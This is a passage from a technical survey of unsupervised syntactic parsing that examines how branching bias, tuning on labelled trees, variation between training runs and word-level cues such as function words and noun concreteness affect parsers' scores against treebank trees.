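2. Copy every sentence, reverse the copy, and replace each word with its partner.
3. Combine the copies with the originals.

Reversing the combined corpus and swapping each word with its partner gives the same corpus. So if a grammar produces the corpus, its mirror image, with the words swapped, produces it with the same probability. The word swap makes no difference to a network that starts with random word vectors. Pretrained vectors would carry information about real words, so Ishii and Miyao ran DIORA without its usual pretrained vectors.

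This corpus gives a parser no evidence for branching left or right overall, so any consistent bias must come from the parser's design or training procedure. Ishii and Miyao measured this bias on scales from −1 (fully left-branching) to +1 (fully right-branching). One scale adds 1 for each node whose right part has more words, subtracts 1 for each node whose left part has more, and divides the total by the number of words minus two. The linguists' tree for "the dog chased a cat" scores 2/3.

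They built corpora from English and Japanese treebank text, with sentences of up to 10 or up to 40 words, and trained each parser 15 times on each corpus. Averaging over runs matters because a single run might favor left- or right-branching trees by chance.

- DIORA's average was close to zero on every corpus.
- PRPN leaned right on every corpus, which agrees with Dyer and colleagues' analysis of its parser.
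- URNNG changed direction. It returned almost fully right-branching trees on the corpora made from short English sentences, leaned right less on those from Japanese, and leaned left on those from longer English sentences.

Ishii and Miyao suggest that URNNG responds to properties such as sentence length and vocabulary size. Its bias therefore can't be summed up in one number or subtracted from its parsing score.

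The method is also limited for all three parsers because their branching bias on symmetric text may differ from their bias on ordinary text, which might contain clues about its direction. Ishii and Miyao show that natural language probably doesn't meet their condition for symmetry. For example, if a language has both subject–verb and subject–verb–object sentences, subjects must swap with verbs to restore the first type after reversal but with objects to restore the second, so no single swap restores both. Failing the condition doesn't prove that the text reveals its direction, and Ishii and Miyao leave that question open.

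### English and Japanese under the same rules

Comparing real languages avoids artificial text, but other differences between the languages and their treebanks can also affect the scores. In 2020, Li, Cao and colleagues compared parsing methods under common rules. They trained five systems on English and Japanese sentences of up to 40 words, without punctuation, and did not use gold trees for tuning. The table gives sentence-level F1 on test sentences of all lengths.

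| System | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 45.5 | 17.3 |
| URNNG | 39.6 | 6.9 |
| DIORA | 47.8 | 35.1 |
| Klein and Manning's 2002 model | 43.6 | 28.6 |
| CCL, an incremental parser from 2007 | 41.7 | 7.7 |
| Right-branching trees | 39.6 | 6.4 |
| Left-branching trees | 9.0 | 20.6 |
| Best possible binary trees | 83.3 | 62.5 |

DIORA beats both mechanical baselines in both languages and reaches a similar share of the ceiling in each (57% and 56%), which is consistent with its near-zero branching bias on symmetric text. Its advantage depends partly on pretrained word vectors. Without them, its English score fell by about 7 points under a slightly different scoring rule. It also depends on its training data, scoring 23.7 on English and 21.9 on Japanese when trained only on sentences of up to ten words. Klein and Manning's model also does well in both languages, but it uses part-of-speech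 tags from the treebanks.

URNNG matches right-branching trees exactly on English, with no variation over five runs, and almost matches them on Japanese, so it had not learned the direction in which Japanese branches. Li, Cao and colleagues note that they had time for only light tuning and that the original experiments trained URNNG on text with punctuation, so this may not be its best performance. Its English result also contradicts the left-branching bias that Ishii and Miyao measured on symmetric text made from English sentences of the same length. The difference illustrates their warning against assuming that a measured bias carries over to ordinary text.

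Branching bias predates neural parsers. CCL, a non-neural parser, beats right-branching trees by 2 points on English but scores 13 points below left-branching trees on Japanese.

### A left-to-right loss that favours left-branching trees

The training objective can create a directional bias even when the parser has none. Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers*, found such a bias in GPST, a language model that learns trees while it learns to predict text.

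GPST has two parts. The generator works like URNNG, building a sentence and its tree together on a stack, but it uses transformers instead of a recurrent network. The composition model works like DIORA. In each training step, the composition model finds a tree, and the system then adjusts both parts as if that tree were correct. The loss is a sum:

*L* = *L*_ae + *L*_ar

*L*_ae measures how well the composition model predicts words from both sides. *L*_ar measures how well the generator predicts the next word or merge from what came before.

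Hu and colleagues observed no left-branching bias with *L*_ae alone, but one appeared when they added *L*_ar. They suggest that left-branching trees give the generator more of the earlier sentence to work with at each step, because its input is the top item of the stack. After "the dog chased a", a left-branching tree has merged all four words into that item, whereas a right-branching tree has merged nothing and the top item is just "a". The generator can still consult its earlier steps, but the left-branching tree makes the earlier words easier to use, so the loss rewards such trees whether or not they suit the language.

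Hu and colleagues fixed this by preventing *L*_ar from adjusting the scores that decide where a span divides, while still letting it adjust the rest of the composition model. The small version of GPST scored 57.5 on English with this change and 42.5 without it. The architecture and training text were the same, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from whether *L*_ar can adjust those scores. The fix doesn't build in a preference for English, because it removes an asymmetry and leaves the choice of branching direction to a loss that uses both sides.

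### How far a right-branching preference explains the scores

The case for branching bias is strongest for BERT with MART and for URNNG without punctuation, whose English scores equal those of right-branching trees. Neither score is evidence that the model encodes syntax. A right-branching preference explains some of PRPN's score. PRPN leans toward right-branching trees on symmetric text and does badly on Japanese, but it beats right-branching trees by 6 points on English in Li, Cao and colleagues' comparison, which a fixed preference alone could not achieve.

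The case that branching bias inflated the scores is weak for DIORA, and weaker still for Yamaki and colleagues' holographic grammar, which scored 30 points above left-branching trees on Japanese. For GPST, the bias that Hu and colleagues had to remove would have lowered an English score rather than raised it.

GPST can also be used to test the other possibility, that a system learns only the general direction in which English branches. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three copies of GPST on about 100 million tokens of English. Against mechanically generated right-branching trees, the copies' trees scored 21.0, 14.1 and 11.5, while the Penn Treebank's own trees score about 40. Against left-branching trees, the copies scored 16.4, 29.9 and 39.8, so the last copy leaned clearly left. The last copy's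 trees still scored 41.1 against those of a parser trained on gold trees, and contained 55% of that parser's constituents. A system that had learned only that English branches right would not produce trees like these.

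## Labelled trees used for tuning, and variation between training runs

A parser can learn from words alone and still score higher because of gold trees, if researchers use those trees to decide which version of the parser to keep. Such tuning matters for premise 3, which says that the match with gold trees comes from the model. Even without it, training the same network twice on the same text can produce quite different parsers, which is also a problem for that premise.

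### How gold trees enter unsupervised parsing

A network's trees change over its many passes through the training text. In early stopping, researchers test the network on validation sentences at intervals and keep the version that did best. If they score it by bracketing F1, they are using gold trees to choose the version. Shi and colleagues report that the original experiments with PRPN, ON-LSTM and DIORA did this.

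Researchers also choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or grammar symbols. Kim, Dyer and Rush used validation trees to choose them for their compound PCFG. A single setting can change a score considerably. In *Probability Distribution Collapse*, the original neural PCFG scored 54.8 with vectors of 128 numbers and 45.4 with vectors of 2,048.

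Extracting trees from a trained network also requires choosing where in the network to look. The distance method for pretrained transformers used validation trees to choose among as many as 348 combinations of layer, attention head and measure. This choice conveys at most 8.4 bits of information (log₂ 348), far too little to specify an English grammar, so the chosen part of the network must already contain whatever structure the extracted trees show. But the claim then covers only that part, which was selected because its trees matched the validation trees.

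ON-LSTM's result depends on which layer the trees are taken from, since only the second layer gives trees that score higher than right-branching ones. Perplexity can't be used to choose the layer, because all three layers contribute to the same predictions.

### Fifteen labelled sentences

Shi and colleagues tuned four parsers with different numbers of labelled trees to measure how much the trees contribute. When they used no trees, they chose the version of each parser with the best perplexity (for the compound PCFG, the best bound on perplexity) or, for DIORA, the lowest error in reconstructing words. When they used trees, they chose the version with the highest F1 on the first 15, the first 55 or all 1,700 sentences of the validation set.

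They then gave the same labelled sentences to an ordinary supervised parser, which learns from the trees directly. They trained it on most of the sentences and kept a few for tuning (10 and 5 when there were 15). The table gives F1 on section 23.

| Parser | No labelled sentences | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| PRPN | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
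| Compound PCFG | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| DIORA | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Supervised | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised, with additions | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

Tuning on 15 labelled sentences raised ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points, PRPN's by 2.2 and DIORA's by 1.1. The compound PCFG's score did not change, which suggests that both tuning criteria picked the same version. Increasing the number of sentences from 15 to 1,700 added less than a point to any of the four scores, but nearly doubled the supervised parser's. Tuning uses gold trees only to choose between trained parsers, and a handful of trees is enough for that.

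With 55 labelled sentences, the supervised parser beat all four unsupervised parsers, including the versions tuned on 1,700. Two additions improved it further. One creates new training sentences by replacing a constituent in one labelled sentence with a constituent from another, even if the result is ungrammatical. The other, self-training, uses the parser to label sentences that have no trees and trains a new parser on the output. With both, 15 labelled sentences were enough to beat ON-LSTM.

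Extra text alone does not explain this advantage. Shi and colleagues also added 10,000 of the recombined sentences, without their trees, to the unsupervised parsers' training text. The compound PCFG's score rose 3 points, ON-LSTM's fell almost 4, and all four parsers stayed below 49.

Anyone who needed a parser and had 55 annotated sentences would have done better to train on them. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the unsupervised parsers learned syntax. The supervised parser could leave phrases flat, as the treebank does, while the other four had to return binary trees. Its word vectors also came from a language model trained on the same newspaper text, so it too used information learned from words alone.

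### Vocabulary size

The compound PCFG's score of 39.2 is 16 points below the 55.2 that Kim, Dyer and Rush reported for it. According to Shi and colleagues, the only major difference between the two setups was the vocabulary. Kim, Dyer and Rush kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with one symbol, while Shi and colleagues kept all 35,000 or so.

About 80% of the words that the special symbol replaces are nouns or adjectives. Shi and colleagues suggest that the symbol therefore works as a rough word class, so the grammar does not have to learn separately how thousands of rare nouns behave. Word counts alone determine which words to replace, so the smaller vocabulary gives the grammar no labelled information. Gold trees affect the result only if someone chooses the 10,000-word vocabulary because it gives better parsing scores. The effect of vocabulary size is larger than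 any of the tuning effects in the table, so a difference in score between two parsers with different vocabularies may come mostly from the vocabularies.

### Why the stopping criterion hardly mattered for PRPN

Shi and colleagues' result for ON-LSTM seems to conflict with the PRPN replication. In the replication, the stopping criterion made little difference to the parsing version, and the language-modelling version did worse with gold trees as the criterion than with word prediction. The apparent conflict is partly explained by the fact that the two studies agree about PRPN, which gained little from tuning on trees in either.

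Htut and colleagues kept the original settings and changed only when training stopped, whereas Shi and colleagues searched for new settings under each criterion, which gives gold trees many more chances to influence the results. In the replication, the parsing version's settings had already been partly tuned for parsing, so stopping its training by word prediction did not remove the influence of gold trees. The language-modelling version is a cleaner test because its designers tuned it for word prediction, and it produced better trees than the parsing version.

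The objection about tuning therefore does not defeat premise 3 for PRPN and DIORA, which lose one to three points without labelled trees. Li, Cao and colleagues' comparison of English and Japanese supports this, since both parsers beat right-branching trees on English without tuning on labelled trees. But about a quarter of ON-LSTM's score comes from the labelled sentences.

### Agreement between runs

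Even with every setting fixed, two training runs differ in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and usually the order of the training examples. If a network finds the structure of English, its runs should arrive at similar trees. Researchers check this with self-F1, which treats one run's trees as the gold standard for another's and averages over all pairs of runs. For *m* runs with trees *T*₁ to *T*ₘ:

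self-F1 = 2/(*m*(*m* − 1)) · Σ F1(*Tᵢ*, *Tⱼ*), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*

Self-F1 is the average F1 score between pairs of training runs, so calculating it doesn't require gold trees. Suppose three runs parse "the dog chased a cat" and return the linguists' tree, the right-branching tree and the left-branching tree. The linguists' tree scores 67 against the right-branching tree and 33 against the left-branching tree, and those two score 0 against each other, so self-F1 is 33.

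The measure comes from *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017), which studied two networks that build a tree for each sentence in order to judge whether one sentence implies another. ST-Gumbel repeatedly joins the best-scoring pair of neighbouring words or phrases until one phrase is left. RL-SPINN uses shift and reduce steps like URNNG's and learns them by trial and error, with correct answers as the reward. Williams and colleagues trained each network five times and chose settings only by performance on the task.

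The table shows Williams and colleagues' results alongside Zhang's for five runs of ON-LSTM. They measured self-F1 on the inference corpus and F1 on the whole Wall Street Journal portion of the treebank, while Zhang measured both on section 23.

| Trees | Self-F1 | Self-F1 of random trees | F1 against gold trees | F1 of random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | 49.9 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
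| RL-SPINN | 92.7 | 32.6 | 13.2 | 21.3 |
| Balanced trees | 100.0 | 32.6 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 56.5 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 20.3 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 65.7 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.3 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 38.1 | 24.8 | 31.7 | 20.3 |

RL-SPINN's runs agree almost perfectly because nearly all of their trees are left-branching; they score 95.0 against strictly left-branching trees. A shift-reduce parser produces such trees if it reduces whenever it can, which it can learn to do without looking at the words. Williams and colleagues could tune RL-SPINN to produce trees more like those in the original RL-SPINN paper, which scored up to 41.7 against an ordinary parser's trees. When they tuned it for the task alone, the score fell to 18.8. The original paper used a different inference corpus, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the more plausible trees depended on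 the settings.

Trees from different training runs of ST-Gumbel agreed only moderately, and mostly on patterns that have little to do with syntax. The model joined the first two words of a sentence in 77% of its parses, which makes sense for "the dog" but not for "Kings frequently". It usually joined a negative word to the next word, producing "not at" from "not at all". It still did slightly better on the inference task (69.5% correct) than a closely matched network trained on treebank-style trees (68.1%), so its accuracy was not a sign that its trees were sensible.

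Runs may also agree on something real that is not English syntax. *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers* (2018) reports two further networks trained on inference. Each network's runs agreed with one another more than random trees do, but they matched an ordinary parser's trees no better than chance. The two networks, one built on shift-reduce parsing and the other on scoring all spans, also agreed with each other almost as well as with their own retrained copies. The shared trees may therefore reflect the task or the training text.

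High self-F1 is therefore a poor sign of correct trees unless the trees also differ from left-branching, right-branching and balanced ones. Low self-F1 is more informative, because runs that disagree widely cannot all be close to the same gold trees. Self-F1 can also help researchers choose a layer when word prediction doesn't determine which one to use. In Zhang's runs, the layer with the highest self-F1 also parsed best, so researchers could have picked it without labels, but self-F1 ranked the other two layers in the wrong order.

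### A seed lottery on an artificial grammar

*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (October 2026), which tested its parsers on an artificial grammar, shows the widest variation. Its network joins neighbouring words step by step until a single small vector represents the sentence, then tries to rebuild the sentence from that vector, on the idea that grammatical groups compress best. A tree is valid if the grammar allows it, and 15% of random binary trees and 42% of right-branching trees are valid.

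Among 96 copies of a model trained on identical data with identical settings except the random seed, the share of unseen sentences that received a valid tree ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. In groups of 24 copies, the median lay between 0.24 and 0.55, so a typical copy did about as well as right-branching trees. Adjusting the learning rate, vector size and other settings did not remove the variation, which the paper calls a "seed lottery".

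A good run could also deteriorate. One copy of the model parsed every unseen sentence validly, but after the researchers reset the learning rate to its maximum and trained it for longer, it parsed only 33% validly. Its performance on the training task improved over the same period, with the share of sentences it rebuilt exactly rising from 6% to 85%.

As a remedy, the researchers rank the copies by agreement instead of by gold trees, measuring how often each copy's trees are identical to those of the others. They keep the top 8 of 24, combine their trees by voting on individual spans, and train a new network on the results. Over the 96 copies, agreement correlated strongly with validity, with a rank correlation of 0.86. In seven repetitions, the final networks gave valid trees for 84% to 99% of unseen sentences.

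Agreement works here because successful runs converge, while failed runs differ from one another. RL-SPINN's runs all failed in the same way, and the same ranking would have favoured the most uniformly left-branching of them. The ranking can't distinguish these two cases, so comparison with mechanical trees is still necessary.

The method also relies partly on labels. The researchers acknowledge that they chose to keep eight copies after seeing scores that depended on the correct trees. When they instead chose the number using a separate artificial grammar, the voted trees' average validity fell from 92% to 88%. They also stopped training early because validity tended to peak and then decline. Seeing that pattern requires knowing the grammar, so the correct answers probably influenced this setting too.

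### What "the model" means in premise 3

Premise 3 attributes the match to "the model", which can mean one trained network or the combination of architecture, text and training objective used to produce it. A network that parses every unseen sentence validly has learned something about the grammar, even if most networks trained the same way have not, because chance would almost never produce that result. One such success therefore supports a claim about that particular network.

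Shen and colleagues' claim that their model can discover syntactic structure is about the training procedure, and a procedure that succeeds only with some random seeds does not reliably produce grammar. Using gold trees to choose the best run or the settings adds a step that the procedure does not include. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the ON-LSTM trained and chosen by word prediction alone is the one that scored 39.0, not the one that scored 51.5.

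### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Shi and colleagues proposed that researchers either tune without labels, or tune on as few labelled sentences as possible and compare the results with a supervised parser trained on those sentences. Recent papers have done more to address variation between training runs than to adopt either proposal.

Yamaki and colleagues report a score of 64.6 for their holographic PCFG, with a standard deviation of 0.4. They also reran SN-PCFG, the grammar theirs builds on, using its public code and settings. Its published score was 65.1, but five new runs averaged 59.7 with a standard deviation of 4.3. The holographic grammar is therefore about 5 points ahead of the rerun but half a point behind the published score. The rerun is the fairer comparison because the same team scored both grammars, although they tuned the settings for their own grammar and kept the published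 ones for SN-PCFG.

Averages reported without a spread can mislead. On Japanese, the original neural PCFG averages 29.2 in Yamaki and colleagues' comparison, almost the same as left-branching trees. The standard deviation is 21.9, so few runs scored near the average. Some parsed Japanese far better than left-branching trees and others far worse. The holographic grammar's standard deviation on Japanese is 0.3.

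Yamaki and colleagues also tuned their settings on English and applied them unchanged to ten other languages. Any gold trees used in tuning were therefore English, and no Japanese trees contributed to the grammar's score of 59.5 on Japanese. This is a good test of whether a score comes from tuning, because there is no reason to expect settings fitted to the quirks of the Penn Treebank to help in other languages.

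*Probability Distribution Collapse* lists the average and the best of its runs separately. For the neural PCFG these are 52.3 and 55.8, and identifying the best run requires gold trees. The paper also lists grammars steered by gold trees separately, as an upper bound. Steering its new grammar with trees from earlier unsupervised parsers cut the standard deviation from 5.2 to 0.3. This stability is weak evidence of correctness, because Park and Kim had earlier found that steering towards random, purely left-branching or purely right-branching trees also reduced the variation. If the earlier parsers were tuned on labelled trees, the steered grammar also depends indirectly on those labels.

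Choosing settings without labels remains difficult because sentence probability, the obvious criterion, is a poor guide to how accurately a grammar parses. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two. In Yamaki and colleagues' results, SN-PCFG gave unseen English text a higher probability than the holographic grammar did, but its parsing score was 5 points lower.

Maveli and Cohen (2021), in *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision*, avoided validation trees in another way. They trained RoBERTa to tell constituents from other spans, using examples generated by a rule. The rule treated whole sentences as constituents and shortened sentences as non-constituents, with one to six words cut from the end in English and words cut from the beginning in Japanese. They chose how many words to cut by checking performance on these artificial examples.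 The parser scored 63.1 on English, but the rule relies on the researchers' own knowledge of which way each language branches, in place of knowledge from gold trees.

The other label-free criterion Shi and colleagues suggested is agreement between runs. Apart from the token-merging work, recent papers mostly report variation between runs without using it to choose a model. Arps and colleagues, for instance, found that the trees from all three architectures they tested varied considerably between retrainings.

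The comparison with a supervised parser trained on a few sentences has had less influence. Neither Yamaki and colleagues nor *Probability Distribution Collapse* includes this comparison in its main results. The holographic grammar's 64.6 is only a few points above the 61.2 that Shi and colleagues obtained from 55 labelled sentences, and the two papers average their scores differently, so it is unclear how many labelled sentences a supervised parser would need to match the best current words-only parser.

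## Word-level cues: function words and concrete nouns

Branching bias and tuning on labelled trees explain little of DIORA's score or the holographic grammar's, but the trees these models produce could still come from something simpler than a grammar. In English, "the" and "a" almost always open a noun phrase, "in" and "of" open prepositional phrases, and "that" often opens a clause. A system that had learned which words open phrases, but not how phrases fit together, would still get many brackets right. This is the lexical-cue explanation, where a lexical cue is information about phrase boundaries that comes from knowing which word is present.

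A parser with only a branching bias would return the same tree for every five-word sentence, because the bias does not depend on the words. A parser that relied on lexical cues would return different trees for "the dog chased a cat" and "dogs chased the big cat". Reversing the text would not reveal this reliance. In reversed English, "the" comes at the end of noun phrases instead of the beginning, and a parser could learn that cue just as well, so the branching gap would be close to zero.

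The two explanations also challenge different premises. A bias in the extraction procedure counts against premise 3, because the match then does not come from the model. A model that picks up lexical cues from its training text has learned something about English, so this explanation challenges premise 4 only if such cues do not count as grammar.

Recall on noun phrases helps distinguish the explanations. Right-branching trees contain hardly more of the correct noun phrases than random trees do, and *Rule Augmented Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2021) reports even lower recall, 11%, for left-branching trees. A parser that finds 70% or more of the noun phrases must be responding to the words, though perhaps only to a few very common ones.

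### The determiner rule

A small rule shows how far one cue can go:

1. Join each determiner ("the" or "a") to the word after it.
2. Treat each pair as a single unit and build a right-branching tree over the units.

The rule divides "the dog chased a cat" into the units "the dog", "chased" and "a cat", then combines them into ((the dog) (chased (a cat))). This matches the linguists' tree, so the rule scores 100, while the plain right-branching tree scores 67. The rule uses only a list of two words and a direction, with no information about subjects, verbs or objects.

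The rule fails when an adjective comes between the determiner and the noun. It parses "the big dog chased a cat" as ((the big) (dog (chased (a cat)))), which splits the subject. Extending each unit to the next noun could fix this, but the rule would then need to know which words are nouns.

Even the repaired rule fails on "the dog in the garden chased a cat". It returns ((the dog) (in ((the garden) (chased (a cat))))), which wrongly groups "the garden chased a cat" as a unit. The determiner and noun mark where "the garden" starts and ends, but neither word shows that the larger phrase "the dog in the garden" also ends there.

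| Sentence | Original determiner rule | Right-branching tree |
|---|---|---|
| the dog chased a cat | 100 | 67 |
| the big dog chased a cat | 57 | 57 |
| the dog in the garden chased a cat | 67 | 33 |

Bracketing F1 misses some of the rule's errors. In "the girl chased a cat with a bell", the bell belongs to the cat, but in "the girl chased a cat with a broom", the broom is what the girl used. Both sentences have the same function words in the same places, so the rule gives them the same tree and wrongly treats "a cat with a broom" as a unit, like "a cat with a bell".

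The treebank leaves the verb phrase in the broom sentence flat, with "a cat" and "with a broom" as separate parts, so a binary parser has to add one extra span there. F1 is 91 whether it adds "a cat with a broom" or the correct "chased a cat". The rule therefore scores 100 and 91 on the two sentences, the same as a parser that attached both phrases correctly.

The usual treebank baselines all ignore the words, so none shows how much of a score a rule like this could reach.

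### A parser trained on photographs and captions

The clearest evidence that a neural parser can get by on a word-level cue comes from a system that is not a language model. Shi, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition*, trained a parser called VG-NSL on about 83,000 photographs with five captions each. VG-NSL never predicts words. It builds a tree from the bottom up:

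1. Each word has a vector of 512 numbers.
2. A small network scores every pair of neighbours, and the parser joins the best pair into a phrase. The phrase's vector is the sum of the two vectors, rescaled to a standard length.
3. The parser repeats this until one phrase covers the whole caption.

During training, each join receives a reward based on how well the new phrase matches the caption's own photograph compared with mismatched photographs and phrases. The paper calls this the phrase's concreteness. "A white cat" should receive a large reward because it fits some photographs much better than others, while "on the" should receive a small one. After training, the parser needs only text.

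Photographs do not show whether "on" in "a white cat on the lawn" belongs with "a white cat" or "the lawn". The team therefore added a "head-initial bias", which reduces the reward when the parser joins an abstract word or phrase to what comes before it. The parser then tends to join "on" to "the lawn". The bias suits English, but the paper notes that it would not work for a head-final language such as Japanese.

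VG-NSL scored 53.3 on captions with the bias and 50.4 without it. PRPN, which the team trained on the captions without the photographs, scored 52.5, though its scores varied much more between runs. These figures are not comparable with treebank scores, because the gold trees came from a supervised parser and right-branching trees score only 22.9 on captions, below the 27.1 of random trees.

The same paper includes a simpler parser that is almost as good. It takes a concreteness rating for each word from earlier work and repeatedly joins the neighbours with the highest average rating. It scored 52.9 with a version of the head-initial bias and 33.2 without it, so the bias helped this parser far more than it helped VG-NSL.

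Some word-level statistics work less well. Shi, Mao and colleagues also split captions where neighbouring words were least strongly associated, measured by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. The resulting trees scored 30.5, barely better than random trees.

### One number per word

Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and colleagues (2020), in *What is Learned in Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition*, asked how much of VG-NSL's machinery its trees require. They cut the information available for parsing decisions from 512 numbers per word to two or one, and replaced the scoring network with simple formulas. In the simplest versions, the score for joining two neighbours is:

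score = (*left* + τ · *right*) / (1 + τ)

where *left* and *right* are the numbers for the two neighbours. With τ = 1 the formula is a plain average. With τ = 20 the right-hand neighbour counts for nearly everything, which builds in a head-initial preference. The number for a new phrase is either the average of its two parts or the larger of them.

Suppose the words of "a cat on the lawn" have the invented values a 1, cat 9, on 0, the 1, lawn 7, and a phrase keeps the larger value. With τ = 20, the parser works as follows:

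1. "A" and "cat" score highest (8.6), so they join and the phrase gets the value 9.
2. "The" and "lawn" are next (6.7), and their phrase gets the value 7.
3. "On" and "the lawn" score 6.7, while "a cat" and "on" score 0.4, so "on the lawn" becomes a phrase.
4. The two remaining phrases join, giving ((a cat) (on (the lawn))).

With τ = 1, the first step is the same, but joining "a cat" with "on" then scores 4.5, while joining "the" with "lawn" scores 4.0. The parser therefore forms "a cat on", then "a cat on the", and ends with a left-branching tree.

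The table gives Kojima and colleagues' results for the training set-up in which the original parser did best. That set-up includes pretrained word vectors and the head-initial bias in the reward.

| Version | Noun phrase recall | Verb phrase recall | Prepositional phrase recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VG-NSL, 512 numbers | 78.3 | 26.6 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| One number, learned weights, phrase takes the average | 77.7 | 26.3 | 72.5 | 55.5 |
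| One number, τ = 1, phrase takes the average | 80.0 | 26.9 | 62.2 | 54.3 |
| One number, τ = 1, phrase takes the larger value | 79.6 | 29.0 | 38.3 | 49.7 |
| One number, τ = 20, phrase takes the larger value | 77.6 | 45.0 | 72.3 | 57.5 |

The best one-number version beats the full parser by 2.6 points. But the last two rows differ only in τ, which the researchers set, and τ accounts for almost 8 points, mostly through verb phrases and prepositional phrases. The score of 57.5 therefore reflects both a word-level cue that the parser learned and a branching preference that the researchers chose. Noun phrase scores hardly depend on τ, as expected if the learned number is enough to find noun phrases.

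Kojima and colleagues found that the number mainly separates nouns from other words and, among nouns, tracks how concrete they are. Its correlation with three existing sets of concreteness ratings was 0.73, 0.75 and 0.89. "Elephant" and "giraffe" came out as very concrete, and "chart" and "spot" as abstract. When the researchers allowed two numbers per word, the pairs fell almost on a straight line, so the parser made little use of the second.

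The one-number trees also resembled the full parser's trees. In this set-up, the two agreed at an F1 of 85.6, compared with 92.8 between two separately trained sets of full parsers. The gap means that the full parser does something the one-number version does not, but this does not raise its score.

In their most telling experiment, they replaced every noun in the test captions with the one the parser treated as most concrete, so that "girl holding a picture" became "elephant holding an elephant". F1 rose from 55.0 to 62.9 for a one-number version and from 54.6 to 60.2 for the full parser. The substitution removes all information that distinguishes one noun from another, so the scores should have fallen if the parser used that information to build better trees.

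Kojima and colleagues used part-of-speech tags to find the nouns, so the rise does not measure what the parser can do unaided. The result also depends on which noun is substituted. In the basic set-up, without the head-initial bias, the top-ranked word was "herd", and substituting it lowered the full parser's score from 51.0 to 47.6. One of the five one-number models in that set-up disagreed strongly with the others. When the researchers left that model out, the top-ranked word was "cat", and substituting it raised the score to 57.2.

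VG-NSL's reward measures concreteness, so training should produce a parser that relies on it. A language model is trained to predict words, and that objective does not favour concrete nouns. The experiments show that a parser can score above 50 on captions with one number per word and a built-in direction, but they do not show that PRPN or a neural PCFG works this way. On captions, PRPN and VG-NSL with the head-initial bias have similar recall by phrase type (73% and 75% of noun phrases, 33% of verb phrases for both), but different methods can find the same phrases.

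Images may not teach a parser anything it can't learn from text. *Re-evaluating the Need for Multimodal Signals in Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Li, Corona and colleagues, 2022) compared parsers that learn from images with a stronger text-only grammar of the same family. The text-only grammar's corpus-level F1 was up to 17% higher in relative terms.

One result from text-only parsing resembles the elephant experiment. The compound PCFG parsed much better when a single symbol replaced the rarer words, most of them nouns or adjectives. In both cases, replacing many different nouns with one token improved the trees, so the trees may depend more on whether a word is a noun than on which noun it is. The comparison is loose because the compound PCFG was trained as well as tested on the altered text, and it can use far more than one number to describe a word.

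### Function words across languages

The determiner rule works in English because "the" and "a" stand at the edges of phrases. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) checked whether function words generally do this, using 339 treebanks covering 186 languages. In the median language, function words stood at a phrase boundary 95% of the time, against 58% for content words. The lowest figure for function words was 55%, in Korean.

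These treebanks link each word to the word it depends on but do not mark phrases, so the researchers had to approximate phrase boundaries from the links. They counted only prepositions, postpositions, determiners and conjunctions as function words, leaving out auxiliaries and pronouns because the approximation misplaces them. They counted only adjectives and numerals as content words. A word also counted as being at a boundary if a neighbouring word of the same class was at one, so "the" in "in the garden" qualifies. The researchers acknowledge that these adjustments reflect English-centred assumptions. Function words are very probably better boundary markers, given the wide gap between 95% and 58%, but the exact size of the gap depends on these choices.

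A function word at a boundary also marks only one end of a phrase, and a parser needs both. The first "the" in "the dog in the garden" starts both "the dog" and the whole phrase, but it doesn't show where either ends.

### Training on altered English

Yang and colleagues tested whether function words help a model learn syntax. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 76 million words of Wikipedia text, then trained new models on each of six altered versions of that text. Their list of English function words has 116 entries.

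They tested the models on minimal pairs, such as "brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him" and the same sentence with "himself" in place of "him". A model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They altered the test sentences in the same way as the training text, and removed the types of pair in which a function word determines which sentence is grammatical. For comparison, they trained five-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it.

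| Change to function words | Example | GPT-2 accuracy | Five-gram accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary English) | a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden | 72.7 | 55.5 |
| One word for each category | the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden | 70.9 | 55.4 |
| Ten invented forms for each word | thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden | 69.7 | 52.8 |
| Moved off phrase boundaries | a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden | 69.7 | 54.5 |
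| Chosen to match the next word | by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Identities shuffled | by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| All removed | dog happily chasing dog garden | 60.7 | 54.1 |

Accuracy is highest on ordinary English, though the drop from using one word per category is not quite statistically significant. The five-gram models score between 52.8 and 56.1 on every version of the text, so GPT-2's higher accuracy does not come from counting short strings of words.

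Removing function words lowers the score by 12 points, but part of the drop is probably due to missing information rather than poorer learning of structure. Accuracy on irregular verb forms, for example, fell from 89.7 to 59.1. In ordinary English, "hidden" needs a word like "had", as in "the dog had hidden a bone". Without function words, "dog hidden bone" and "dog hid bone" both appear in the training text, so a model no longer has the evidence it needs to distinguish the two forms.

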